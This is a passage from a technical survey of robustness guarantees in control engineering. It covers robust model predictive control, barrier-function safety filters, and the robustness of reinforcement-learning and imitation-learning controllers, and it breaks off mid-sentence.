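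A more general argument avoids the optimal cost's continuity altogether. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, compare the new plan with a candidate, which consists of the old plan without its first input plus one input from a simple backup controller at the end. The cost of a fixed candidate changes continuously with the starting state, even where the cost of the best plan jumps. If the candidate still satisfies the constraints from the disturbed state, then

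V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) - α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

where V is the cost of the controller's plan. This is the ISS-Lyapunov inequality in discrete time. The controller need not find the best plan, only one no worse than the candidate, which matters because nonlinear planning problems often have no solver that can guarantee the optimum in the time available.

The argument depends on the candidate remaining feasible. Allan and colleagues use a terminal region in which the backup controller moves states on the edge into the interior, which leaves room for a disturbance. The terminal region in the two-state example was a single point, so it left no room. Allan and colleagues also replace hard state constraints with penalties. Their theorem guarantees that some positive limit on the disturbance exists for each bounded set of starting plans, but it does not give the limit's value.

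The argument also holds for discrete inputs, since it uses continuity in the state and not in the input. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, applies it to a car whose controller chooses the engine speed and one of five gears. However, the controller must be able to hold the target using small adjustments. A heater that is either off or at full power cannot hold a temperature exactly, so the theory requires a continuous actuator to make the adjustments near the target.

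ISS treats model error as an outside disturbance and so guarantees only that the state ends up near the target. If the error vanishes at the target, as the term d·x did in the first section, the state may still converge to the target exactly. Research published in 2025 gave conditions for such convergence in MPC with input limits and terminal constraints.

### Tightening the constraints

With hard state constraints, Koehler, Soloperto and colleagues note, the margin of nominal MPC can be arbitrarily small or absent. The usual remedy is to plan against stricter limits than the real ones. Consider

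x⁺ = x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

Without corrections, each future step could add 0.1 to the prediction error, which could grow to the whole range over a ten-step plan. If the controller instead cancels half of any deviation from the plan at each step, the deviation e obeys e⁺ = e/2 + w and never exceeds 0.2. A plan that stays within 0.8 then keeps the real state within 1, provided it also leaves 0.1 of the input range for the corrections.

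A less wasteful version tightens the limit gradually, by 0.1 for the next step, 0.15 for the one after, then 0.175, and so on towards 0.2. These amounts are just large enough to keep the candidate plan feasible. After one step, the state that was planned for three steps ahead is now two steps ahead, and the disturbance has moved it by at most 0.025, the difference between 0.175 and 0.15. The inequality for V above then gives ISS on the set of states from which a plan exists. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2007), in *Nominally Robust Model Predictive Control With State Constraints*, proved robust stability for nonlinear plants without requiring a specially constructed terminal cost.

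The reserve grows with the disturbance bound. A bound of 0.25 halves the usable range, and a bound of 0.5 leaves only the point zero. If the real disturbance exceeds the bound, the controller may have no feasible plan and therefore no defined output.

Soft constraints avoid that outcome. Schoellig and colleagues describe the standard form, in which the plan may exceed a limit by ε with a penalty of λ₁ε + λ₂ε². The linear term matters most because a large enough λ₁ gives the same plan as hard limits whenever those limits can be met. For example, minimizing (x - 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1. A linear penalty alone gives the same answer once λ₁ reaches 2, whereas a quadratic penalty alone always leaves the solution over the limit by 1/(1 + λ₂).

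*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) lets the plan start away from the measured state, with a penalty that depends on the gap. The closed loop is ISS, and the total constraint violation is bounded even under large disturbances, for which constraint tightening alone gives no guarantee.

### Software and finite-state machines

Computer programs have no natural measure of the size of a change. Flipping one bit can alter a number by one or by a billion, or send the program down another branch. The designer must therefore choose a measure of distance before giving a graded guarantee for software.

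A program's specification contains assumptions about its environment and guarantees about its own behaviour. Ordinary correctness lets the program do anything once an assumption fails, just as a nominal stability proof permits anything once w is non-zero. *Synthesizing Robust Systems* (Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, 2009) calls a system k-robust if it makes at most k times as many errors as its environment, plus a constant.

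Tabuada, Balkan and colleagues (2012), in *Input-output robustness for discrete systems*, adapted input-output stability from control theory. The designer assigns a whole number to the deviation of each input history from the nominal one, and likewise for outputs. The output deviation O at step t must then satisfy

O(t) ≤ max over s ≤ t of μ(γ(I(s)), t - s),

where I(s) is the input deviation at step s, γ is a gain and μ shrinks to zero as the time since s grows. This has the form of Grüne's version of ISS, in which the effect of a past disturbance fades at a stated rate. Because the deviations are whole numbers, a fading effect disappears completely after finitely many steps.

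Three receivers each track a signal that stays constant in normal operation. The first copies each received bit. The second outputs the majority of the last three bits. The third receives "change" or "no change" and flips its output on "change". A fault corrupts one received bit.

| Receiver | One isolated fault | Faults in two of every three bits | Steps a fault can matter | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
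| Copy | 1 wrong output | 2 of 3 outputs wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three | none wrong | all outputs wrong | 3 | 1.5 |
| Change signal | all later outputs wrong | 1 of 3 outputs wrong | no limit | none |

The value is 1.5 because a wrong majority needs at least two corrupted bits among three, and each corrupted bit takes part in three votes, so there are at most 3/2 wrong outputs per fault. The majority vote is worse than copying by this measure, although it removes every isolated fault. An engineer who expects rare, scattered faults would still choose it, because the ratio k describes the worst pattern of faults, as the H-infinity norm describes the worst frequency.

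A system can also satisfy one definition and not the other. Suppose a memory cell stores a corrupted bit until someone reads it, and reading clears the cell. Each fault causes at most one wrong output, so k is 1. But the wrong output may come a year after the fault, and no fixed μ allows that. Tabuada and colleagues require the effect of an occasional fault to end within a fixed time, which a bound on the total number of errors does not ensure.

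For finite-state machines, algorithms can check both properties. To find k, for example, a program searches for the cycle of states with the highest ratio of output errors to faults. In the majority receiver, that cycle has two faults in every three bits. These guarantees have bounded slopes but cannot be continuous in the usual sense, since the smallest non-zero disturbance is one fault. They also depend on the chosen method of counting, and the same difficulty arises with language models, whose outputs are also discrete.

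### Staying inside a set

In control theory, stability concerns reaching a target, while safety means never leaving a set of acceptable states. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a later violation may already be unavoidable even when a system satisfies its limits now. For example, a car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h from one metre away has not hit it yet, but cannot stop in time.

Describe the safe set as all states with h(x) ≥ 0, and let the plant be x' = f(x) + g(x)u. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some input achieves

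h' ≥ -α(h),

where α is a class K function extended to negative arguments. At the boundary h is zero, so h' cannot be negative and the state cannot leave. Further inside, the state may approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets. A safety filter applies the input closest to the requested one that satisfies this inequality.

In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2019) studied how much of this guarantee remains when a disturbance is added to the input. A system is input-to-state safe if it stays within an enlarged version of the original set, where the amount of enlargement is a class K function of the disturbance's size.

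Consider the unstable plant

x' = x + u + d, with the limit x ≤ 1.

With h = 1 - x and α(h) = ah, the inequality for d = 0 becomes u ≤ -x + a(1 - x). Suppose the operator always asks for more, so the filter applies exactly this limit. The loop is then x' = a(1 - x) + d. If the state starts at or below 1 and d never exceeds D,

x(t) ≤ 1 + (D/a)(1 - e^(-at)).

The protected set grows from x ≤ 1 to x ≤ 1 + D/a. A constant disturbance can bring the state arbitrarily close to the new edge, so the bound is tight. The factor 1/a is the gain of the scalar loop in the first section, but here distance is measured from the edge of a set instead of from an equilibrium.

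In higher dimensions, the effect of d on h depends on b(x), the gradient of h multiplied by g(x), and may be large at some states. Kolathaya and Ames add b to the input, which contributes |b|² to h'. The disturbance subtracts at most |b||d|. Since |b|² - |b||d| is never below -|d|²/4,

h' ≥ -α(h) - |d|²/4,

and h stays above α⁻¹(-D²/4). In the example this gives x ≤ 1 + D²/(4a), which is a much smaller violation than D/a when D is small.

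### Reserving room for a stated disturbance

A robust barrier design instead chooses a bound D₀ in advance and permits no violation for any disturbance up to it. In the example the filter becomes

u ≤ -x + a(1 - x) - D₀.

If D is at most D₀, the state never passes 1. The theorem covers no larger disturbance.

In the example, the two designs give the same controller when D₀ = 1. Because b is -1, the redesign of Kolathaya and Ames lowers the input by 1, which is what the robust filter does with D₀ = 1. This controller therefore prevents any violation up to D = 1 and limits any violation to at most D²/(4a) for every D.

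The second guarantee assumes that the actuator can always supply the required input. The table shows the state that the loop approaches under a constant disturbance D when the actuator can supply at most 2 in either direction and a = 1.

| Reserve D₀ | D = 0 | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.75 | D = 1 | D = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | no bound | no bound | no bound |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | no bound | no bound |
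| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | no bound |

Without a reserve, the violation grows in proportion to D until D = 0.5. Beyond that, the plant's own growth and the disturbance together exceed the actuator's limit, and the state diverges. The full reserve keeps the state within its limit up to D = 1, but no gradual violation precedes failure, and at D = 1.1 the state diverges. The full reserve also reduces the operating range, since the undisturbed state can rest no higher than 0 although the limit is 1. The middle row combines the approaches, with no violation up to D = 0.5 and a violation of D - 0.5 from there to D = 0.75.

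For digital controllers, Schoellig and colleagues give the discrete-time condition b(x⁺) - b(x) ≥ -α(b(x)), where b is now the barrier function itself and α(r) may not exceed r. If α(r) = λr and a disturbance lowers b by up to D per step, b stays above -D/λ. Since λ is at most 1, a filter without a reserve can't reduce the worst violation below D. In continuous time, a larger a could make the worst violation as small as desired if the actuator were strong enough.

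In their 2026 survey, Schoellig and colleagues describe robust barrier functions, which include the uncertainty in the barrier inequality, and predictive safety filters, which tighten the constraints of a planned backup trajectory. In their worst-case form, both require the designer to supply a bounded set of disturbances. When these filters supervise a learned controller (discussed in a later section), that set must also include the errors of the learned model.

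## What training does to robustness, 2018 to 2026

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program runs the plant or a simulator, adds up a reward, and adjusts the controller's parameters to increase the total. Imitation learning fits a controller to an expert's recorded actions. Both fields call the controller a policy.

Training raises two questions about robustness, which are whether the finished policy tolerates disturbances and model errors in use, and whether the training process tolerates errors in its own data and gradients. On the first question, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning that uses no model of the plant as "none intrinsic" in their table of methods.

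### Doyle's plant without a model

In 2018 Venkataraman and Seiler treated a sampled version of Doyle's LQG problem as a reinforcement-learning task. Their policy had four adjustable parameters and received only the measured output. They started from 30,000 random policies, took 100 gradient steps from each and kept the best result.

The best policy had a cost 8.3 per cent above the LQG optimum. Its loop stayed stable for plant gains from 0.9633 to 1.0109 and had a phase margin of 0.33 degrees. These margins are slightly wider than those of the optimal controller, but a gain increase of 1.1 per cent still makes the loop unstable. The policy is fragile because the reward contained no penalty for fragility. Noisy training data cannot be the cause, since Venkataraman and Seiler computed the cost and its gradient exactly.

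Their second plant was a simplified flexible aircraft with a lightly damped vibration. Across 25 training runs the cost varied only from 0.0075 to 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. The disk margins varied far more, with the weakest policy tolerating a gain change of 1.3 per cent and the strongest 31 per cent, so a low cost was a poor guide to the margin.

### Random errors during training

Venkataraman and Seiler then multiplied the plant's input by a random factor between 1 - b and 1 + b during training. This is a simple case of what robotics researchers call domain randomisation, which means training on randomly varied simulators.

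The method works because an unstable loop has an infinite long-run cost. If b = 0.1 and the factor stays fixed during each run, the policy trained without perturbations is unstable for about three quarters of the possible factors, so its average cost is infinite. A search that minimizes the average must find a policy that is stable over almost the whole range.

Venkataraman and Seiler tried values of b up to 0.4. On both plants, raising b increased both the disk margin and the cost under nominal conditions, so the designer can use b to trade performance for robustness. Adding more process noise is no substitute, since it reduces the margins on Doyle's plant.

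### What tests of a trained policy can show

*React to Surprises* (2025) later tested trained policies under larger changes, using different pole masses on a linear cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole. An LQG controller designed for the nominal mass performed worse than the best nonlinear policy.

Successful runs are weaker evidence than a margin. If one per cent of the possible plants destabilize the loop, 100 random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing all of them. After 100 successes, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about three per cent of plants drawn in the same way fail. In the feedback loop that Barmish and colleagues constructed, the dangerous parameter values lie on a line, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting.

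Short tests can also miss a slow instability. With a plant gain 0.2 per cent too high, Doyle's original continuous-time LQG loop is unstable, but a deviation takes about 45 time units to double. In a test of 10 units, it would grow by only about 16 per cent. Random gains also give no information about robustness to delays or other errors that the simulator leaves out.

Adversarial training searches for bad cases instead of drawing them at random. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) combined it with a proof of stability for every plant in a set that includes a range of gains. The measure of success was the area of starting angles and angular velocities that the proof covered. Before training it was 6.0 rad·rad/s. Training only the Lyapunov-like function in the proof, with the controller fixed, raised it to 7.1, and training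 both raised it to 8.1. About half of the improvement therefore came from a better proof about the same controller. (The next section explains how such proofs work for neural networks.)

### How small errors compound in imitation learning

An imitation learner is trained on the expert's actions only in the states the expert visited. A small mistake moves the plant to a slightly different state, where the policy may make a larger mistake and move the plant further from the expert's states. Researchers call this compounding error.

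Incremental ISS would limit the damage. Suppose that, in the loop formed by the learned policy and the real plant, deviations between trajectories decay by a factor ρ per step, up to a constant C. Suppose also that the policy has Lipschitz constant L. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the loss in use is then at most

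C(2 + L)/(1 - ρ)

times the training error, the total difference between the policy's and the expert's actions along the expert's trajectories. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9 the factor is 30, however long the task. This is a graded guarantee, but it requires the learned loop to be stable. The expert's loop may be stable while the learner's is not.

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues shows how badly this can go. It assumes a very favourable setting:

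- The plant is incrementally ISS with exponential decay, both by itself and under the expert's control.
- The plant and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations contain no noise.
- The learner doesn't know the plant's equations and cannot experiment or ask the expert for more data.
- The learned policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, apart from random noise that is the same in every state.

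Even so, there are families of problems on which every such learner does badly in the worst case. If ε is the training error that a good algorithm achieves, the expected loss over H steps is at least a constant times the smaller of 1.05ᴴε and a ceiling that depends on how much curvature the policy is allowed. The factor 1.05ᴴ doubles about every 14 steps and reaches about 130 at H = 100. If the plant may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2ᴴ and the bound holds without any restriction on the policy, although the number of states must grow slowly with H.

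Imitating text or chess moves does not have this problem in the same form, because the actions are discrete and a learner can match the expert exactly most of the time. Earlier theorems use this to show that errors grow at most polynomially. When actions are continuous, even an excellent fit almost never matches the expert exactly.

### Two plants with the same demonstrations

The proof rests on a pair of plants, each with its own expert. With one choice of the free parameter in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, the first plant is

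x₁⁺ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ and x₂⁺ = -0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂,

and the second is

x₁⁺ = -0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ and x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ + u₂.

Both are stable without control. The first expert applies u₁ = -1.4x₁ - 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁, and the second applies u₁ = 0.9x₁ - 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. With either expert, x₁ becomes zero after one step and x₂ shrinks to a fifth of its value.

If every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays zero, both experts apply u₁ = -0.6x₂, and the recorded data are identical. The learner can copy this action, but it must guess a response ax₁ for non-zero x₁. The next value of x₁ is (1.4 + a)x₁ in the first plant and (a - 0.9)x₁ in the second. Stability requires a to be below -0.4 in the first and above -0.1 in the second, so no choice works for both. The best compromise, a = -0.25, lets the magnitude of x₁ grow by 15 per cent per step in either plant, and an error of 0.001 exceeds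 1 within 50 steps.

The first plant would have been safe without any control, because the coupling through x₂ keeps x₁ from growing. The expert's action cancels that coupling and replaces it with feedback on x₁, which the demonstrations never show. A learner that copies only the cancellation removes the plant's own protection. The full proof adds a nonlinear region where the learner can only approximate the expert, and this approximation error causes the first deviation in x₁.

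In simulations of their construction, Simchowitz and colleagues saw the learned policy's error when run rise during training, while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on the expert's stability and a small training error, but it is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that a typical robot task behaves this way.

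### Executing several actions before looking again

One remedy is to have the policy react to measurements less often. Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and execute several of them before using a new measurement. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can restore stability if the plant is stable without feedback.

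A scalar example shows the mechanism. Let x be the deviation from the expert's path, with x⁺ = 0.8x + u. The learned policy applies u = 0.3x, which pushes the state away from the path. It plans with a wrong internal model, x⁺ = 0.2x + u, which predicts that the deviation will halve at every step. If the policy measures the state at every step, the true deviation grows by 10 per cent each time. If it executes a chunk of ℓ planned actions before measuring again, the deviation is multiplied by 2(0.8)^ℓ - 0.5^ℓ over the chunk.

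| Actions per chunk | Deviation after one chunk, relative to its start | Average factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

With chunks of three or more actions, the loop is stable, although the policy and its model are as wrong as before. The plant's own decay shrinks the deviation before the policy can amplify it again. In Zhang and colleagues' general theorem, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. With chunks of that length, the loss in deployment is within a constant factor of the training error for any task length. The policy's internal model may be inaccurate, but the policy must stabilize it.

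In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of predicted actions sharply raised the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action did not have the same effect. The arm's low-level controller tracks position commands, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the plant controlled by the policy stable. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance. If a plant's deviations grow by 20 per cent per step, an error at the start of an eight-step chunk grows more than fourfold by the end.

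Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether the assumption of a stable plant holds in practice, using twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He added a small error to one action, about as large as a trained policy's typical mistake, and measured how much the resulting deviation grew. In one set of runs the simulator replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and in the other the policy replanned at every step.

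Most states gave no clear result. Among the others, deviations grew more often than they decayed when the actions continued unchanged. On three tasks, the median growth rate along human demonstrations was between 0.009 and 0.017 per step, so a typical deviation grew by 24 to 50 per cent over 24 steps. The median rate was higher on the tool-hanging task. Replanning rarely turned clear growth into clear decay.

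Goyal concludes that error decay alone cannot explain why chunking works. But his measurements do not refute the theorem's assumption, because incremental ISS allows a deviation to grow at first by up to a constant factor C, and he found that most growth occurs early in the window. A large C weakens the bound and increases the required chunk length. Nobody has yet measured C and ρ well enough to say whether the theorem covers these tasks.

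### Demonstrations with noise

The other main remedy changes the data. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the plant executes them, but record the action the expert intended. The noise moves the plant off its usual path, and the record shows how the expert recovers. In the pair of plants above, a small push would make x₁ non-zero and reveal which expert is acting.

For smooth plants and policies, they bound the loss in use by a constant times

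T/σ² × (training error),

where T is the task length and σ the size of the noise, up to a limit that depends on the smoothness. (Here both the loss and the training error are sums of squared deviations.) The plant may be unstable without control, provided that the expert stabilizes it. The loss now grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially.

The noise enters the plant through its inputs, as a policy's mistakes do, so it moves the state most in the directions where those mistakes grow fastest. It does not have to move the state in every direction, unlike the persistent excitation that adaptive controllers need.

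Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance in the experiments. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise, because otherwise the learner sees too little of the expert's normal path. On simulated running robots, this method did about as well as methods that repeatedly collect corrections from the expert. Zhang and colleagues caution that random pushes may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

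Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved that ordinary imitation avoids exponential error growth when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) instead replaces continuous actions with a finite set and controls the rounding error. This control is essential because rounding errors can also compound exponentially, as Simchowitz and colleagues warn.

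### When the training process is disturbed

The second question is about the algorithm that trains the policy. Training is also a dynamical system, in which the state is the current policy, each update is a time step, and errors in data or gradients are disturbances. The definition of ISS therefore applies to it directly.

Policy iteration, one of the oldest training methods, alternates between two steps. It evaluates the long-run cost of the current policy, then uses that cost to compute a better policy. For the plant x' = x + u with cost ∫(x² + u²)dt and u = -kx, let a = k - 1 be the closed loop's decay rate. One round of policy iteration changes it to

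a⁺ = a/2 + 1/a.

The optimum is a = √2. The loop is barely stable at a = 0.1, and six rounds from there bring a to within 0.001 of the optimum.

Suppose each round adds an error of at most ε to the new policy. If ε is below 0.7, then from the first update onwards each round at least halves the deviation from √2 before adding at most ε, so the deviation ends up at no more than 2ε. If the errors can reach √2, a single error can move a from its optimum of √2 to zero, where the loop is no longer stable and its cost is infinite.

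Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for sampled linear plants with any number of states. Near the optimum, the distance from it after i rounds is at most

σⁱ × (starting distance) + c/(1 - σ) × (largest error),

with σ below 1 and c a constant. In the scalar example, σ is 1/2 and c is 1. They also show that training can start from any stabilizing policy. For each such start and each desired accuracy, there is a positive limit on the errors below which every later policy stabilizes the plant and the distance from the optimum eventually stays within that accuracy. If the errors fade to zero, training converges to the optimum. They call the property small-disturbance ISS, because it holds only below a threshold. The theorem proves that the threshold exists without giving its value.

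The errors may come from noisy measurements, an inaccurate plant model or a calculation that stopped early. The result covers linear plants with quadratic costs and a fully measured state, so it does not apply to a neural network trained on images.

Sontag, Jiang and colleagues later studied gradient flows in the same way. In a gradient flow, the policy moves continuously in the direction that reduces the cost fastest. For the scalar plant, starting at x = 1 and with an error e in the gradient, this gives

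a' = 1/a² - 1/2 + e.

| Constant gradient error e | Decay rate a that training reaches | Cost (optimum 2.41) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 2.42 |
| 0.4 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| 0.49 | 10 | 6.10 |
| 0.5 | no limit | no limit |

The threshold exists because the slope of the cost never exceeds 1/2 when the gain is too high. A gradient error larger than that exceeds the slope everywhere, so the gain rises forever. When the gain is too low, the term 1/a² grows without bound as the loop approaches instability, so no bounded error can push a to zero. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) reports this effect in a small neural network controlling a scalar plant. When the network started with a small stability margin, training quickly increased it.

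### A robust process with a fragile result

These theorems bound the finished policy's distance from the optimum, but they do not make it robust, because the optimum itself may be fragile. The search on Doyle's plant used exact gradients, so its training disturbance was zero, yet the policy it found still failed at a gain error of 1.1 per cent. The encouraging behaviour of the scalar network does not carry over to this plant. In a scalar loop with a measured state, the decay rate is also the tolerated model error, so a cost that rises near instability protects the margin, but in Doyle's plant the cost is a poor indicator of a small margin.

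A sampled controller can have a narrow stability margin even when it measures the full state. For the system x⁺ = 10x + mu, with a nominal m of 1, the optimal feedback gain lies between 9.9 and 10 for all choices of cost weights, and the loop loses stability if m is wrong by about 10 per cent. An algorithm that reliably finds this optimum will therefore produce a controller with that narrow margin.

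*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) makes the same distinction and addresses both questions in one algorithm. The algorithm searches only policies whose H-infinity norm from disturbance to output stays below a chosen γ. The small-gain theorem then guarantees that the closed-loop system remains stable under every model error of norm up to 1/γ. An inner loop finds the worst disturbance for the current policy, and an outer loop improves the policy against it. Both loops have small-disturbance ISS.

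In the continuous-time scalar plant, the ordinary optimum, k = 2.41, gives a norm of 1.85 from the disturbance to the state and input together. Keeping the norm below 1.5 requires k above 3.30, which raises the guaranteed tolerance to model error from 0.54 to 0.67 and the nominal cost by at least 7 per cent. The designer still has to choose the limit on the norm, γ, before training, and Cui and colleagues' method needs a starting policy that already meets it.

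## Learned controllers with a proved gain bound, 2019 to 2026

A learned controller needs a separate proof of its robustness margin, because a low training loss does not guarantee one. Designers can restrict the network so that every choice of weights satisfies a bound, check the network after training, or treat the errors of a learned model as a disturbance in a robust design.

### Networks that cannot exceed a chosen gain

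A recurrent network has an internal state that carries information from one step to the next. Take one with a single state s, input v and output u:

s⁺ = a·tanh(s) + v and u = bs.

The slope of tanh is never above 1, so |s⁺| ≤ |a||s| + |v|. If |a| is below 1 and s starts at zero, the gain from v to u is at most |b|/(1 - |a|), in the peak norm and the energy norm alike. To cap the gain at γ, let training adjust two unrestricted numbers p and q, and compute the weights from them:

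a = tanh(p) and b = γ(1 - |a|)tanh(q).

Every choice of p and q then gives a gain below γ, so an ordinary gradient method can search over them without constraints. If training stops early, the resulting network still satisfies the bound.

In a 2023 journal article, Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester applied this principle to much larger networks, which they called recurrent equilibrium networks. Each network connects a linear system in a loop with a layer of activation functions and solves an equation at each step to find the layer's output. A formula turns unrestricted training parameters into weights that satisfy a stability condition and a prescribed gain bound.

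In the architecture used in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026), a bounded gain in the controller is enough to make the closed loop stable, which is not true in general. The controller runs a model beside the plant and subtracts the predicted state from the measured one. For the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w and an exact model, the difference is w, whatever the controller has done. The network computes u from this difference alone, so there is no feedback around the network, and all signals stay bounded if the plant and the network are both stable. Conversely, every controller that stabilizes such a plant corresponds to some stable network in this position.

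The restrictions exclude some useful behaviour:

- An unstable plant needs an ordinary stabilizing controller before the network can take over the rest of the task.
- Under a constant disturbance w, the example settles at 2(w + u). Removing the deviation completely takes u = -w, and therefore a network gain of 1. With a cap of 0.8, at least 0.4w remains.
- The single-state network forgets its starting state, as recurrent equilibrium networks do. It cannot remember indefinitely which side of an obstacle it chose.

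A larger gain also reduces the model error that the loop is guaranteed to tolerate. If the true plant is x⁺ = (0.5 + d)x + u + w, the computed difference becomes w plus d times the previous state, which puts the network in a feedback loop. The plant model has a gain of 2, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability if 2(γ + 1)|d| < 1. The guarantee covers errors below 0.25 in magnitude for a network with a gain of 1, and below 0.1 for a gain of 4. Saccani and colleagues assume an exact model in their proofs and list robustness to model error as future work.

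### Changing the network while it runs

A trained network may become less suitable when its task changes. Replacing it is risky because switching between two controllers can destabilize a loop that each would stabilize alone. Saccani and colleagues derive a condition for replacing it safely.

The new network starts with its internal state at zero and receives the plant's current state xᵢ as if it were a fresh disturbance. Over the interval until the next update,

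‖x‖ ≤ g(h + 1)(|xᵢ| + ‖w‖),

where g is the plant's gain and h is the new network's gain. Every update therefore adds another |xᵢ| to the total, and infinitely many updates could add up to an infinite amount. To prevent this, the designer chooses a sequence of budgets rᵢ whose total is finite in the norm being used. An update may go ahead only if

g(h + 1)|xᵢ| ≤ rᵢ.

In the scalar plant, g is 2. With a budget of 0.4, a network of gain 1 can replace the old one only once |x| is at most 0.1, and a network of gain 4 only once |x| is at most 0.04. If the condition fails, the old network stays in place.

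For disturbances with a finite peak, any bounded sequence of budgets keeps the state bounded, but this bound is not graded because it still includes the budget when the disturbance is zero. Saccani and colleagues obtain ISS by making each budget a decaying multiple of |x(0)| plus a fixed multiple of the disturbance's peak, and assuming that every scheduled update meets the condition. The future peak is unknown, but the proof also holds for a budget based on the largest disturbance so far, because that budget is smaller.

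In one of their simulations, two robots with nonlinear friction pass through a narrow gap. Every two time steps, a program re-optimizes a recurrent equilibrium network over the next 25 steps, using three sampled disturbance sequences. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35.1 per cent below that of a network trained once in advance. When the robots also received two sudden pushes, the reduction was 40.3 per cent.

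The drawback is the computation required during operation. In a second simulation, with moving obstacles, the program took 100 gradient steps for every 0.05 seconds of simulated time. The proof guarantees stability but not collision avoidance, since the cost function only penalizes collisions. The proof also uses the energy norm, in which a disturbance that never ends is infinitely large, so Saccani and colleagues treat the disturbance as zero after the simulation's last step.

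### How long a recurrent network takes to recover

Engineers also use recurrent networks as plant models. Schoellig and colleagues list ISS and incremental ISS among the guarantees available for these networks. Incremental ISS is useful because the network's internal state has no physical counterpart, so sensors cannot measure it. A network that starts from the wrong state, or has just processed faulty sensor data, must return to the trajectory it would otherwise have followed.

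The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, shows what determines the recovery time. It has a memory c that changes according to

c⁺ = fc + ig,

where f and i are gates with values between 0 and 1, and g is new information between -1 and 1. Suppose for now that all three depend only on the current input. Compare a network that has suffered a sensor fault with a copy that has not. Once both receive the same inputs again, the difference between their memories is multiplied by f at every step.

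| Largest value of the gate f | Steps for the difference to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |

The recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the fault's effect, so recovering from a fault ten times as large takes 50% more steps. The recovery time is also roughly inversely proportional to 1 - f. An LSTM gets its long memory from a value of f close to 1, so a designer who wants quick recovery has to give up some of that memory.

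In a complete LSTM the gates also depend on the network's previous output h, so an error in the memory can change the gates. Write C and H for the differences in memory and output between the two copies. They satisfy inequalities of the form

C⁺ ≤ FC + LH and H⁺ ≤ C⁺ + KH,

where F is the largest value of f, and L and K bound the effect of the previous output. The differences are certain to vanish if L is below (1 - F)(1 - K). With F = 0.9, K = 0.02 and L = 0.05, they shrink by about 5 per cent per step, and a hundredfold reduction takes roughly 92 steps instead of 44. At L = 0.098 the guarantee disappears. Even a certified network can be part of an unstable loop, since its output may change the inputs it later receives.

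### Bounding a network after training

If the network already exists, the simplest bound on its gain is the product of the norms of its weight matrices, which limits the Lipschitz constant when the activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1. It can be very loose. The two-neuron network

f(v) = max(0, v) - max(0, v - 1)

follows its input between 0 and 1 and is constant elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both weight matrices have norm √2, and the product is 2. Ten copies in series still have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of the norms is 1,024.

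Even the exact constant may be too crude, because it leaves out the sign of the output. The output of f lies between 0 and its input, so the integral quadratic constraint for a saturated actuator also applies to f. For larger networks, a program can write one such inequality for every neuron and search for a weighted combination that proves stability. Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas used quadratic constraints of this kind to verify neural networks. The matrix inequality grows with the number of neurons, which limits the method to fairly small networks.

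### Checking a learned Lyapunov function

Another approach is to learn the stability proof together with the controller, as Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao did in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). One network represents the controller and another represents a Lyapunov function V. Training adjusts both until V decreases at every sampled state. V could still increase between the samples, so a solver then searches the whole region for violations, and any violating state it finds becomes a new training sample.

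Their proof assumed exact dynamics without disturbances. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow a disturbance d that enters through a matrix G and has a known bound, |d| ≤ ε(x). Along the worst disturbance, V changes at the rate

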